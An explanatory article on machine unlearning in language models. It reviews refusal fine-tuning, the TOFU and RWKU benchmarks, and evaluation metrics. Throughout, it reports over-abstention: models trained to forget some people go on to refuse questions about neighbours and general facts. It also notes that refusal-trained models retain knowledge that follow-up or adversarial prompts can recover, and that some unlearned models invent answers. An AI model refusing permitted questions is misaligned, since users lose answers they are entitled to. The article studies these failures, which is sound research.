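# How "I don't know" unlearning spreads to knowledge a language model should keep

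## Training a model to say "I don't know" about chosen people

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds, or no longer reveals, a chosen part of what it learned. For large language models, which power chatbots, that part is often information about a person. These models train on huge amounts of web text and memorize some of it, including information about private individuals. Someone could invoke the right to be forgotten, found in laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, to make a chatbot stop answering questions about them. Retraining the model from scratch without the relevant text would be the clean way to comply, but it is far too expensive to do for each request, and finding every passage about one person in a web-sized corpus is hard. Developers therefore alter the finished model, mostly by fine-tuning, which means continuing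 its training briefly on a small set of chosen examples.

One of the simplest ways to make a model forget a person is to fine-tune it to answer "I don't know" to any question about them. The model learns to refuse those questions, but it often also starts refusing questions about other people, and sometimes about general knowledge, that it should still answer.

Suppose a model can answer questions about two novelists, A and B, and A wants the model to forget her. The developer writes twenty questions about A, such as "Where was author A born?" These questions and their true answers make up the *forget set*. For training, the developer replaces each true answer with a *refusal target*, such as "I'm not sure." *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark of fictitious authors, used a list of 100 such replies, from "I don't have that information" to "That's a mystery to me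 as well." Supervised training on the questions paired with these replies is called *refusal fine-tuning*. Papers also call it IDK fine-tuning, rejection tuning or preference optimization, though the last term usually means something else.

The *retain set* is everything the model must still answer correctly, such as B's biography and the capital of France. The developer can train the model on part of this set and hold back the rest for testing. A *neighbor* is a retained person, question or fact that is close to the forget target in subject, relation or wording. B is a neighbor of A, while the capital of France is much further from A.

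When the developer tests the model after unlearning, it answers "I'm not sure" when asked where author A was born, as intended, but it gives the same answer about author B. The refusal about B is *over-abstention*, which means refusing a question that the model could answer before unlearning and should still answer. If the model never knew B's birthplace, "I'm not sure" is an appropriate answer, and a tester who doesn't measure what the model knew before unlearning will count such refusals as damage.

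### Prescribing a reply, or only suppressing one

Most unlearning methods that retrain the model's weights minimize a sum of two terms:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss drives the change on the forget set, the retain loss protects answers on the retain set, and the number λ sets the balance between them. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) sort the methods by whether the developer specifies what the model should output in place of the true answer. Methods that specify a reply are called *targeted* unlearning, and refusal fine-tuning is the standard case. Its forget loss, −log p(refusal | question), shrinks as the refusal becomes more probable and does not include the true answer.

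*Untargeted* unlearning makes the true answer less likely without specifying what the model should say instead. Its most basic form, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to make the true answer less probable. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides untargeted methods into those that push the model's output probabilities away from the original model's and those that scramble the model's internal representations of the forget set.

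Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because an answer's probability can always get smaller. Continued training therefore damages the model's general ability to form sentences. Maini and colleagues give an example from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained for two passes with a variant of gradient ascent. Asked about a fictitious author's future plans, the model started a sentence about a book series and ended it with "running running running", even though the variant included a retain term. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a later method, makes smaller updates as the answer's probability falls. This delays the collapse, but the model's answers are often fluent and wrong.

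A deeper objection to untargeted unlearning is that its usual ideal, a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set, can itself make things up. When the dataset's authors are fictitious, researchers can build that model directly by fine-tuning a base model on only the retained authors. Yuan and colleagues tested such a model on questions about the other authors, and it invented answers. Asked what one unseen author's parents did for a living, it said the father was a renowned makeup artist and the mother a research scientist, but in the dataset he is a civil engineer and she is unemployed. The team then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare each reply with the reference answer. A reply counted as a hallucination if it answered the question directly and contradicted the reference, while an admission of ignorance never counted. By that test, the model hallucinated on 74% of the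 forget-set questions.

The figure is probably higher than it would be for chatbots in general, because this model's last training consisted of confident answers about invented novelists. Still, an untargeted method that succeeded perfectly on this benchmark would produce a model that invents biographies for the people it had forgotten. Yuan and colleagues point out that other people may believe the invented details about someone who asked to be forgotten, and that correcting those details may force the person to publish the facts they wanted removed.

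Untargeted methods that avoid gibberish do not produce refusals by themselves either. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The original model refused 1.85% of them. After unlearning with RMU, a method that steers the model's internal activations toward a random vector, the model had lost the knowledge but refused only 1.36% of the questions.

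A prescribed "I don't know" is attractive because it is readable and predictable, and it states no falsehood about the person. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 180 papers, reports an ongoing disagreement over whether unlearning requires this reply. Some researchers want an explicit "I don't know", while others are content if the model doesn't produce the material.

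The loss in refusal fine-tuning never involves the true answer, so training can leave the knowledge in the model. Gu and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to refuse the WMDP questions, with an added loss that protects retained answers, still scored high on the same material in multiple-choice form. This is a serious defect for someone who wants data erased. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a choice between deletion methods with unstable outputs and refusal methods that adversarial prompts can get around. On the retain set, though, it means that a model that refuses to give B's birthplace may well still contain that information.

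### Three failures that look alike

Yuan and colleagues show that models that had unlearned twenty authors failed in different ways on one retained question, about a romance author from Kingston, Jamaica. The correct answer is Jordan Sinclair. The model trained with refusal fine-tuning replied that this was a mystery to it as well. An NPO model answered that Kingston had no renowned romance authors. A gradient-ascent model produced a fragment of another name followed by stray Cyrillic characters.

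The refusal may conceal an answer that the model still has. The NPO reply is false, and the user gets no warning. Lost knowledge is harder to identify from a reply because the term describes what remains inside the model. A model that has lost a fact might output nonsense, a guess or an accurate "I don't know." The distinction matters because a developer facing over-abstention needs to teach the model when not to refuse, while one facing lost knowledge has to restore the missing facts.

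A single accuracy figure doesn't show why a model failed to answer correctly. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, a paper on models that read images as well as text, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that a low score on the forget set may reflect real forgetting, indiscriminate refusal, random guessing or a broken model. A low score on the retain set is ambiguous in the same way, but there all four outcomes are bad.

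### The measures and how to read them

**ROUGE-L recall** measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's reply. It is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reference. One reference answer in the benchmark of fictitious authors is "Yevgeny Grimkov has published nine novels till date." An NPO model replied that Yevgeny Grimkov has published five novels till date, and then listed several titles. The reply matches seven of the eight reference words, so its recall is 0.88, even though the number of novels is wrong. The correct answer "He has written nine books" would score 0.25. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a project that tests unlearning metrics, also warns that a model can score well by matching parts of the answer unrelated to the target fact.

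A low ROUGE score means only that a reply shares few words with the reference. It does not show that the model refused, because gibberish or a wrong answer that shares no words with the reference would score zero, just as "I'm not sure" would.

**Answer probability** is the average probability the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the true answer, regardless of what it would output itself. The tester feeds it the question and then the true answer one token at a time, and records the probability of each token given the correct ones before it. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. Maini and colleagues take the geometric mean, while Yuan and colleagues define theirs as the arithmetic mean.

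This is why a model can refuse every time and still score well. For example, refusal training might cut the probability of the first token in a ten-token true answer to 0.01, because the model now favors opening with "I'm", while each of the other nine tokens keeps a probability of 0.95 once the correct opening is in place. The ordinary mean of these probabilities is 0.86 and the geometric mean is 0.60, but a model that always picks its most likely next token will never begin the true answer. A high answer probability with a low ROUGE score suggests that the model has learned to refuse but still retains the answer.

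This is only a strong hint, and the model's replies are needed to settle the question. Maini and colleagues note that a model may also start answering wrongly while the probability it gives the true answer stays the same. That probability also partly reflects how easy a sentence is to finish once someone else has started it.

**Entailment** checks meaning. A separate language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares each reply with the reference answer, and the score is the share of questions where the inference holds. For the retained fictitious authors, Yuan and colleagues test whether the reply follows from the true answer, so a reply that adds invented details fails. The number in the Grimkov reply is enough to make it fail. A refusal also fails, so although entailment distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than ROUGE does, it cannot tell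 a refusal from an error.

**Refusal rate** is the share of questions on which the model declines or says it does not know. It should be near 100% on the forget set and near zero on retained questions that the model could answer before. It is the only measure here that counts over-abstention directly. However, a model that refuses once may answer when asked again. When Gu and colleagues added refusal fine-tuning to a model already unlearned with RMU, it refused 63% of the WMDP biology questions when first asked. After a simple follow-up, it still refused only 26% of all the questions.

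**Model utility** combines the scores on knowledge to be kept into one number, usually their harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Maini and colleagues combine nine scores, from three measures on each of three question sets (retained fictitious authors, real authors and world facts). If eight of the nine are 0.80 and the last is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71, but the harmonic mean is 9 / (8/0.80 + 1/0.01) = 9/110, or about 0.08. The designers chose the harmonic mean so that good scores could not mask a collapse in one of them. However, a utility near zero doesn't show which score collapsed, or how.

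Yuan and colleagues' results after unlearning ten fictitious authors show how the measures can be read together. The three models below were trained with different forget losses but the same retain loss, which was ordinary training on retained answers. The ROUGE, probability and entailment columns refer to retained fictitious authors, while utility here combines six measures over all three question sets.

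| Forget loss | ROUGE-L recall | Answer probability | Entailment | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.013 | 0.740 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.029 | 0.0004 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| NPO | 0.532 | 0.317 | 0.287 | 0.547 |

Utility collapsed equally in the refusal and gradient-ascent models, and their ROUGE scores are nearly the same, but the probabilities they assign to the true answers differ by three orders of magnitude. Refusal fine-tuning left the true answers likely but made "I don't know" more likely. Gradient ascent reduced the probability of the true answers to almost zero, and the model's output on these questions was close to a single token repeated. The NPO model has much higher utility, but it matches only about half the words of the reference answers and passes the entailment test on fewer than three questions in ten, which suggests that it still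 answers but is often wrong.

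## 2024: the first test on fictitious authors

Much of the early evidence on how far refusals spread comes from TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Maini and colleagues released in January 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors. A developer fine-tunes a model on all the pairs, then tries to make it forget some of the authors.

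The authors are invented because nobody knows how many web pages about a real person were in a model's original training data. An invented author appears only in the fine-tuning data, so the experimenter controls everything the model has seen about them. Maini and colleagues had in mind a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article.

When the team first had GPT-4 invent a trial batch of 50 authors without constraints, it gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and often used words like "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. To make the final 200 authors more distinct, the team chose each one's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and supplied title words from a list of real books. The biographies became more varied, but the questions still cover much the same topics for every author, and the team instructed GPT-4 to put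 the author's full name in each question. A question the model should forget may therefore differ from one it should still answer in little except the name.

Fine-tuning raised the ROUGE-L recall of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters from 0.36 to 0.98 on a sample of the questions. The starting score is a useful reference point because a model that has never seen these authors still gets 0.36 from fluent guesses that share words with the true answers.

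The benchmark has three levels of difficulty. The developer must remove 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1, 5 or 10% of the data, or 40, 200 or 400 questions. Three sets of questions then measure the damage at growing distance from the forget set:

- **Retained fictitious authors**, who come from the same fine-tuning data as the forgotten ones.
- **Real authors**, whom the model knows from its original training.
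- **World facts**, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

### The refusal loss and how much it covers

TOFU's version of refusal fine-tuning gives the retain loss and the forget loss equal weight:

L = L(retain) + L(forget questions relabelled with refusals)

Each L is the average negative log-probability per token of the answer the developer wants. The training program assigns each forget question one of the 100 refusals at random. For each forget question, it also draws one retained question at random and keeps its true answer. The model trains on batches of 32 and goes through the forget set five times.

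Maini and colleagues named this method preference optimization because they had started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model to prefer one reply over another. They found the DPO loss unstable and hard to optimize, so they replaced it with ordinary supervised training but kept the name.

The pairing is one-to-one because Maini and colleagues require the computation for unlearning to grow in proportion to the number of examples to forget, which rules out retraining from scratch. A developer asked to forget two authors should not have to go through the other 198 again. As a result, many retained questions never come up during unlearning.

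We can estimate the size of that gap from the expected share of retained questions that the program draws at least once. For n independent draws from N retained questions, this share is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. Five passes over 40 forget questions make 200 draws from 3,960 retained questions, and the same calculation applies to the larger forget sets.

| Forget set | Retained questions (N) | Draws in five passes (n) | Share drawn at least once | Approximate number of updates |
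|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 authors, 40 questions | 3,960 | 200 | 5% | 6 |
| 10 authors, 200 questions | 3,800 | 1,000 | 23% | 31 |
| 20 authors, 400 questions | 3,600 | 2,000 | 43% | 62 |

If the program never drew the same question twice, training would include 5, 26 and 56% of the retained questions at the 1, 5 and 10% levels. Coverage is higher when counted by author. About 64% of retained authors would have at least one question in the training at the 1% level, and nearly all would at the 5 and 10% levels. The retain loss draws only on fictitious authors, so it covers no real authors or world facts at any level.

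The experiments showed nearly the opposite of what coverage alone would suggest, which is that forgetting two authors should do the most damage to the retained authors and forgetting twenty should do the least.

### A zig-zag in utility

Maini and colleagues tracked two scores for each model during training, model utility and *forget quality*. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with one never trained on the forgotten authors. For each forget question, they take five wrong answers and a reworded version of the true one. If the true answer is that Carmen Montenegro mainly writes historical fiction, a wrong answer might be that she mainly writes romance. They divide the average probability of the wrong answers by the probability of the reworded true answer, adjusting for length. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test of whether the two models' ratios follow the same distribution.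 A value above 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference between the models, which is the aim.

Under refusal training, the two scores followed what the paper calls a zig-zag path. Utility first fell drastically while forget quality improved, then recovered gradually while forget quality decayed. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with the same retain loss, followed a similar path, but gradient ascent alone did not. Maini and colleagues suggest that the two losses conflict and that training balances them unstably.

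When trained to refuse, a model plausibly first learns to refuse almost everything, because this is the quickest way to reduce the forget loss, and only later learns from the retained examples whom it should still answer questions about. Whatever the cause, the measured damage depends on when the developer stops training, because a model at the low point of the zig-zag looks much worse than the same model some updates later.

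Refusal training also did poorly on forget quality. No method in the paper scored above 0.05 on the 1% forget set. Refusal training scored low partly because forget quality depends on the probabilities of true and false answers, while the refusal loss acts on the probability of "I don't know".

### Decline by distance, and the overfitting argument

In the paper's best-known observation about spread, Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make Llama 2 forget ten authors and measured ROUGE on each test set. The score dropped sharply on the retained fictitious authors. It also dropped on real authors, but stayed higher, and it barely changed on world facts. They call this *knowledge entanglement*, meaning that what the model knows about one subject is linked to what it knows about similar ones, so removing the first disturbs the second.

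The written analysis describes this orderly decline only for gradient difference, so it is not a finding about refusals. An appendix plots the same curves for refusal training, in two models and at all three forget-set sizes, but the text does not analyze them.

Maini and colleagues also give a general reason why unlearning spreads. To forget one author, a model must change its behavior only on questions about that author. This is overfitting, a close fit to particular examples that does not carry over to similar ones. Developers normally try to prevent it, and the usual training methods favor patterns that do carry over. They conclude that it would be unsurprising if a model that unlearned some biographies then answered biographical questions about Barack Obama incorrectly. The Obama example is an illustration rather than a measured result, and it concerns wrong answers in general rather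 than refusals.

Suppose, for example, that refusal training pairs forty questions about authors A and C with "I'm not sure" or a similar answer. These examples fit the rule "refuse questions about A and C", but they also fit "refuse questions about authors" and "refuse questions". Only the retained examples contradict the broader rules, and at the 1% level there are just 200 of them.

However, standard training can evidently tie a behavior to a name. Before unlearning, the same model had learned 200 separate biographies through ordinary fine-tuning, with the same batch size and learning rate. Learning the biographies took about 625 updates (five passes over 4,000 questions in batches of 32), while forgetting ten authors took about 31. Some of the spread may therefore come from stopping training before the model has learned which names are the exceptions, rather than from a basic inability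 to learn them.

If the overfitting argument is right, unlearning should also do less damage to knowledge that is less similar to what the model was trained to forget, because a pattern carries over most easily to similar cases. The damage from gradient difference fits this prediction, but refusals spread further.

### Refusals to commonsense questions

Three months after TOFU appeared, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, used it to test NPO, their slower-acting alternative to gradient ascent. They compared NPO against refusal fine-tuning with a retain loss and against DPO, which they ran with and without protection for the retain set. They ran every method on the chat version of Llama 2 for ten passes, twice as many as in TOFU, and averaged the scores over five random seeds.

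DPO differs from refusal fine-tuning because its loss contains the true answer. For each forget question it is

−(1/β) log σ( β log[p(refusal) / p₀(refusal)] − β log[p(answer) / p₀(answer)] )

Here p₀ is the probability under the model before unlearning, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly changes in these probabilities affect the loss. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely or the true answer becomes less likely. If refusals spread only because refusal fine-tuning ignores the true answer, DPO should do better.

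Zhang and colleagues report "excessive ignorance" from both kinds of method: the models answered commonsense questions with "I don't know" or something similar. They found refusal fine-tuning more stable than gradient ascent. They say its answers may be tolerable for a developer who only wants to stop undesirable output, but unsatisfactory if the goal is to imitate a model that never saw the data. That goal is debatable, since Yuan and colleagues showed that such a model invents biographies, but refusing commonsense questions is a defect under either goal.

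Only the NPO methods scored above 0.05 on forget quality when the model had to forget ten authors. When it had to forget twenty, all the older methods, including refusal fine-tuning and DPO, failed again.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss in their own method from 0 to 5 and found that utility rose steadily with it. They kept equal weights throughout in their refusal baseline, so their experiments do not rule out that a heavier retain loss would have prevented some of the refusals.

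### The damage by set and size

Both papers show the effect of refusal training on each test set only as curves, so exact scores come from later reruns. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that blurs the model's attention to particular words and compares it with reruns of the older methods. The setup follows TOFU's published code and training settings. The table gives ROUGE-L recall for three methods, all with ordinary training on retained answers as the retain loss.

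| Method | Authors forgotten | Forget set | Retained fictitious authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal fine-tuning | 2 | 0.009 | 0.471 | 0.866 | 0.858 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 10 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 20 | 0.011 | 0.141 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| DPO | 2 | 0.363 | 0.887 | 0.926 | 0.880 |
| DPO | 10 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.282 |
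| DPO | 20 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.175 |
| Gradient difference | 2 | 0.418 | 0.819 | 0.893 | 0.869 |
| Gradient difference | 10 | 0.005 | 0.160 | 0.359 | 0.847 |
| Gradient difference | 20 | 0.002 | 0.355 | 0.552 | 0.853 |

When the model has two authors to forget, refusal fine-tuning behaves as the distance argument suggests. Scores on real authors and world facts barely drop, while the score on the retained fictitious authors falls to 0.471. The entailment score, which checks the meaning of the replies, is 0.52 on these retained authors, compared with 0.95 for DPO. We would expect roughly these figures if the model refused a little under half of the questions about the other 198 authors. DPO looks harmless with a forget set this small, but it also seems to refuse less consistently on the two authors it should forget. It scores 0.363 on them, about the same as a model never trained on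 them, while refusal fine-tuning scores 0.009.

When the refusal model has to forget ten authors, distance from those authors no longer protects its other knowledge. It scores almost zero on every test set and exactly zero on world facts. Gradient difference on the same task follows the order that Maini and colleagues described, scoring 0.160 on fictitious authors, 0.359 on real authors and 0.847 on world facts. DPO falls between the two. It keeps about a third of its two-author score on world facts but loses nearly everything about both real and fictitious authors.

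Other measurements suggest that these low scores come from refusals. The refusal model scores 0.013 on retained fictitious authors, far below the 0.36 of a model that has never heard of them, so it has stopped producing even text that resembles an answer. Its *token entropy*, a measure of variety that approaches 1 when a reply repeats no words, is about 0.95 or higher on all three test sets, so its output is not repetitive gibberish. Gradient difference, by comparison, has a token entropy of 0.22 on the fictitious authors.

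The model also seems to have kept much of its knowledge. For real authors and world facts, TOFU measures the probability of the correct answer relative to a list of wrong ones. Between the two-author and ten-author runs, this score fell only from 0.474 to 0.449 on real authors and from 0.445 to 0.435 on world facts. ROUGE fell from about 0.86 to zero because the model no longer gave answers, even though the relative probability of the correct ones had hardly changed.

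Surprisingly, the damage eases slightly in the twenty-author run, and the order of the test sets reverses. The retained fictitious authors, who are closest to the forgotten ones, recover to 0.141, while real authors and world facts stay at or below 0.02. A simple explanation is that the retain loss is computed only on fictitious authors, so it can help preserve answers to questions close to the forget set, even though that closeness also exposes them to refusals. The run also has about twice as many updates as the ten-author run, so it may have gone further along the zig-zag, into the stage where utility returns.

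In 2024, Yuan and colleagues obtained scores of 0.473, 0.013 and 0.142 for refusal training on the retained fictitious authors at the three sizes, nearly identical to the 2026 figures. Both teams started from the same released model and used the same main settings, so their agreement is little evidence of how other models would behave. Results for gradient difference varied more between the two runs, though scores on world facts fell least in both. In Yuan and colleagues' ten-author run, gradient difference scored 0.029 on fictitious authors, zero on real ones and 0.414 on world facts.

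Results from a newer model give some independent support. Zare Zade and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse, using a retain loss that keeps the model's output probabilities on retained questions close to the original ones. Its model utility was 0.737 after forgetting two authors, 0 after ten and 0.217 after twenty. Llama 2 scored 0.671, 0 and 0.075 with the same loss. Both models scored lowest at ten authors, and Llama 3.1 recovered more at twenty.

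### What coverage can and cannot explain

Coverage of the retained questions rises from about 5% with two authors to forget to 23% with ten, yet the damage goes from partial to nearly total. Thin coverage therefore cannot explain why the larger forget set does more harm. It could still contribute to the damage at every size, because the number of refusal examples rises fivefold and may outweigh the benefit of better coverage. The model also has five times as many names to single out. To isolate the effect of coverage, an experiment would have to hold the forget set and the number of updates fixed and vary only the retained questions.

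Coverage also doesn't explain the differences between test sets. Real authors and world facts have no coverage at any forget-set size, yet the model's performance on them stays almost intact when it forgets two authors and collapses when it forgets ten. Performance on these sets therefore depends on how much refusal training the model gets and how far the effect spreads.

For the fictitious authors, the scores limit how much a question could have benefited from appearing in the retain loss. The retained test questions come from the same pool as the training draws, and in the twenty-author run about 43% of that pool should have been drawn at least once. Suppose the model scored zero on every question that was never drawn. The drawn questions would then average 0.141 / 0.43, or about 0.33, to produce the overall score of 0.141. That average is still below the score of a model that has never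 seen the authors. The same calculation gives about 0.05 for the ten-author run.

The estimate assumes that the test questions came up in training as often as the rest of the pool. Most of those that came up would have appeared only once or twice, perhaps early on, while every forget question appeared five times. Even so, including a question in the retain loss did little to keep the model answering it. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the loss raising the probability of the true answer without directly lowering that of the refusal.

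## 2024: refusals spread to questions about real people

Unlike TOFU's invented authors, real people appear on many web pages, and a model's knowledge of them overlaps with its knowledge of films, companies and other people. *RWKU* (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning; Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning on 200 famous people. In the main experiment, refusal fine-tuning removed most of Llama 3's correct answers to questions about the chosen person. It also lowered the model's score by nearly half on questions about related subjects, which the model should have kept answering. Yet the model could usually still fill in a missing word in a sentence about the person or the related subjects.

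### What to forget and what to keep

To choose the people, the team sorted a public ranking of famous people by Wikipedia page views and took the top 200. Fame matters because a developer can only remove knowledge the model already has. The team checked for this knowledge in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-2, which had all memorized these people's pages better than little-read pages or pages too new to be in their training data.

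The developer starts with only the model, a person's name and a short description. Jin and colleagues supply no forget set or retain set for training because they consider both unrealistic. Finding every passage about a person is difficult, and giving the model sensitive text again could leak it a second time. A practical retain set would be a tiny sample of the model's knowledge, and any bias in that sample could affect the result.

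One of their examples is Stephen King. After unlearning, the model should not be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. To find such neighbors, the team followed the links on King's Wikipedia page and filtered the linked subjects by popularity and GPT-4's judgment. GPT-4 then wrote test items about each neighbor, with instructions not to mention King. The neighbors for Taylor Swift include the singer Zayn Malik, and those for the businessman Mark Cuban include the internet company Broadcast.com. These neighbors are less closely related to their targets than those in TOFU, where the nearest neighbors are other authors with much the same list of questions.

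The test items come in two formats. A *question* asks for a fact directly, such as the pseudonym King has published under. A *blank* is a sentence with a word or phrase missing, such as one about King's birthplace in Maine that leaves out "Portland". The benchmark has 2,879 questions and 3,268 blanks about the 200 people, and 5,533 questions and 5,846 blanks about their neighbors.

The team kept only the items about the famous people that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered correctly, and built the neighbor items in a similar way. So when Llama 3 fails on a neighbor item after unlearning, the likely cause is the unlearning rather than a gap in its original knowledge.

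### Refusal data written by the model itself

The team had no forget set, so they used the original model to write one. They gave it the short description of the person, asked it to generate a question from what it knew, and replaced its answer with one of TOFU's 100 refusals. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs with the usual refusal loss and no retain loss. Unlike TOFU's training data, theirs contained no questions that the model should answer.

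The published samples for King are long questions that all mention him by name. Two have nearly the same wording and the same answer, a fictional town in Maine. Another dates *Carrie* to 1977, though it came out in 1974. Such errors probably matter less here than in ordinary training, because the model only learns to refuse the question.

The training samples are also close to knowledge the model should keep. One asks which King novel is about a haunted hotel and became a film with Jack Nicholson, and the model is trained to refuse it. The neighbor test asks for the name of the hotel in the film of *The Shining* and which actor plays Jack Torrance (Jack Nicholson). The model has to refuse the first question and answer the other two, though it has seen no examples of the difference.

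### Refused questions and completed sentences

In the main experiment, Jin and colleagues made Llama 3 forget one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people. The table gives ROUGE-L recall multiplied by 100. The original model also scores below 100, so its score is the baseline for the other rows.

| Method | Forget questions | Forget blanks | Neighbor questions | Neighbor blanks |
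|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.4 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| Refusal fine-tuning, all weights | 13.4 | 72.7 | 45.6 | 86.9 |
| Refusal fine-tuning, LoRA | 49.6 | 85.4 | 74.1 | 87.3 |
| Prompt only | 1.9 | 26.2 | 46.5 | 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 31.6 | 39.1 | 73.6 | 84.6 |
| NPO, all weights | 21.0 | 33.4 | 69.9 | 76.0 |
| DPO, all weights | 38.5 | 46.3 | 51.3 | 59.2 |

When all its weights were trained, the refusal model lost 82% of its original score on questions about the forgotten person and 47% on questions about neighbors. On fill-in-the-blank sentences, it lost only 15% for the forgotten person and 9% for the neighbors. So the model lost more of its score on direct questions about neighbors, which it should have answered, than on incomplete sentences about the person it was supposed to forget.

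This suggests that the refusals followed the question format for both forget and neighbor questions. The training data consisted entirely of questions, so a model that refuses questions but still completes sentences fits the data perfectly. The subject still mattered, because the loss was much larger on forget questions than on neighbor questions. The model seems to have learned something between "refuse questions about King" and "refuse questions".

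The other methods in the table suggest that blanks are not simply harder to disturb than questions. Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO all trained on model-written biographies that contained no questions. (DPO here rewards an invented biography over an accurate one, whereas in the TOFU experiments it rewarded a refusal.) Gradient ascent lowered the score by 45 points on forget questions and 47 on forget blanks, and by 12 points on neighbor questions and 11 on neighbor blanks. NPO and DPO did similar damage in both formats. Of the training methods, only refusal fine-tuning left a wide gap between the formats. With LoRA, the gap appeared only for the forgotten person, but when all the weights were trained, it appeared for neighbors too.

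These methods differ from refusal fine-tuning in their losses as well as their training text, so they don't isolate the effect of the format. The two test formats also differ in their instructions as well as their grammar. The model is told to complete the blank in one and to answer briefly in the other. Some blanks also nearly give the answer away. In one, the missing word is from the title of the novella behind *The Shawshank Redemption*, and the sentence begins with the film's name. A cue that strong could draw out an answer where a question would get a refusal.

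A cleaner test would vary the format, the wording and the person separately, as researchers began to do in 2025. Developers can also put incomplete sentences into the refusal data, as in *RULE* (2025), a reinforcement-learning method tested on RWKU. That should make refusals about the target more consistent, but it might also make the model refuse to complete sentences about neighbors if there are no retained examples in the same format.

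The high score on forget blanks is bad for someone who wants to be forgotten, because the model still completed sentences with Mark Cuban's birthplace and Warren Buffett's year of birth after refusal training. Jin and colleagues suggest that such a model may have forgotten how to use its knowledge while still storing it. A simpler explanation is that it learned to refuse questions and little else changed. Its average loss on passages about the forgotten person, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well, was 226.7 before training and 222.7 afterwards, while NPO raised it to 278.9.

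### Refusals or wrong answers

If refusals caused the entire drop in score on neighbor questions, the model would be refusing a little under half of the neighbor questions it used to get right. Wrong answers also get low ROUGE scores, so ROUGE alone cannot confirm this.

The team's published replies do include clear cases of over-abstention. The model trained to forget Taylor Swift replied that it didn't have the answer when asked for the title of Zayn Malik's first solo album, a question the original model had answered correctly. The model trained to forget Mark Cuban correctly filled in AudioNet as the former name of Broadcast.com, but replied only "NOANSWER" when asked how much Yahoo! paid for the company.

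Jin and colleagues write that refusal fine-tuning usually leads the model to refuse, while gradient ascent, NPO and DPO tend to produce wrong answers. Refusals are therefore the most plausible cause of the drop on neighbor questions. But the published replies are a few chosen examples, so they can't be used to estimate a refusal rate. The average over 100 people also doesn't show whether the model refuses about half the questions for everyone, or nearly all of them for some people and few for others.

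A later experiment shows that similar ROUGE scores on this benchmark can come from different kinds of replies. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, used reinforcement learning to make a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model forget ten of RWKU's people, one at a time. They rewarded refusals in one set of runs. In another, they rewarded replies that avoided both refusals and a list of words tied to the person. RWKU's combined forget score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by a median of 0.26 in the first set and 0.22 in the second.

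They then had another language model judge the replies to questions held back from training. The models rewarded for refusing refused or avoided the topic on a median of 100% of these questions. The other models did so on about a third, and revealed facts about the person in 45% of their replies. From the forget scores alone, the two kinds of model would seem to behave much alike. The experiment covered only scores on the person to be forgotten, but the neighbor scores come from the same measure and have the same weakness.

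### Changing less of the model

Jin and colleagues also trained Llama 3 to refuse with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The score on neighbor questions fell only from 85.3 to 74.1, but the score on forget questions was still 49.6. The model trained with LoRA kept more neighbor knowledge mainly because it forgot less of what it was supposed to forget.

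For each point LoRA removed from the score on forget questions, it removed 0.42 points from the score on neighbor questions, compared with 0.63 for training all the weights. This doesn't show that LoRA is more precise, because the two models stopped at very different levels of forgetting, and refusals might spread faster as training pushes the forget score closer to zero. Gradient ascent and NPO, which trained all the weights, lowered the neighbor score by less than 0.3 points by the same calculation.

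The LoRA results also complicate the case that refusals depend on the prompt format. On the facts the model was trained to forget, scores fell by 27 points for questions and less than one point for fill-in-the-blank prompts, but on neighboring facts the losses were similar, at 11 and 8 points. Fill-in-the-blank scores on neighboring facts were about the same after LoRA as after full training, even though full training caused far more forgetting. The drop in those scores therefore does not seem to grow with the strength of the refusal training, and refusals may not be the cause.

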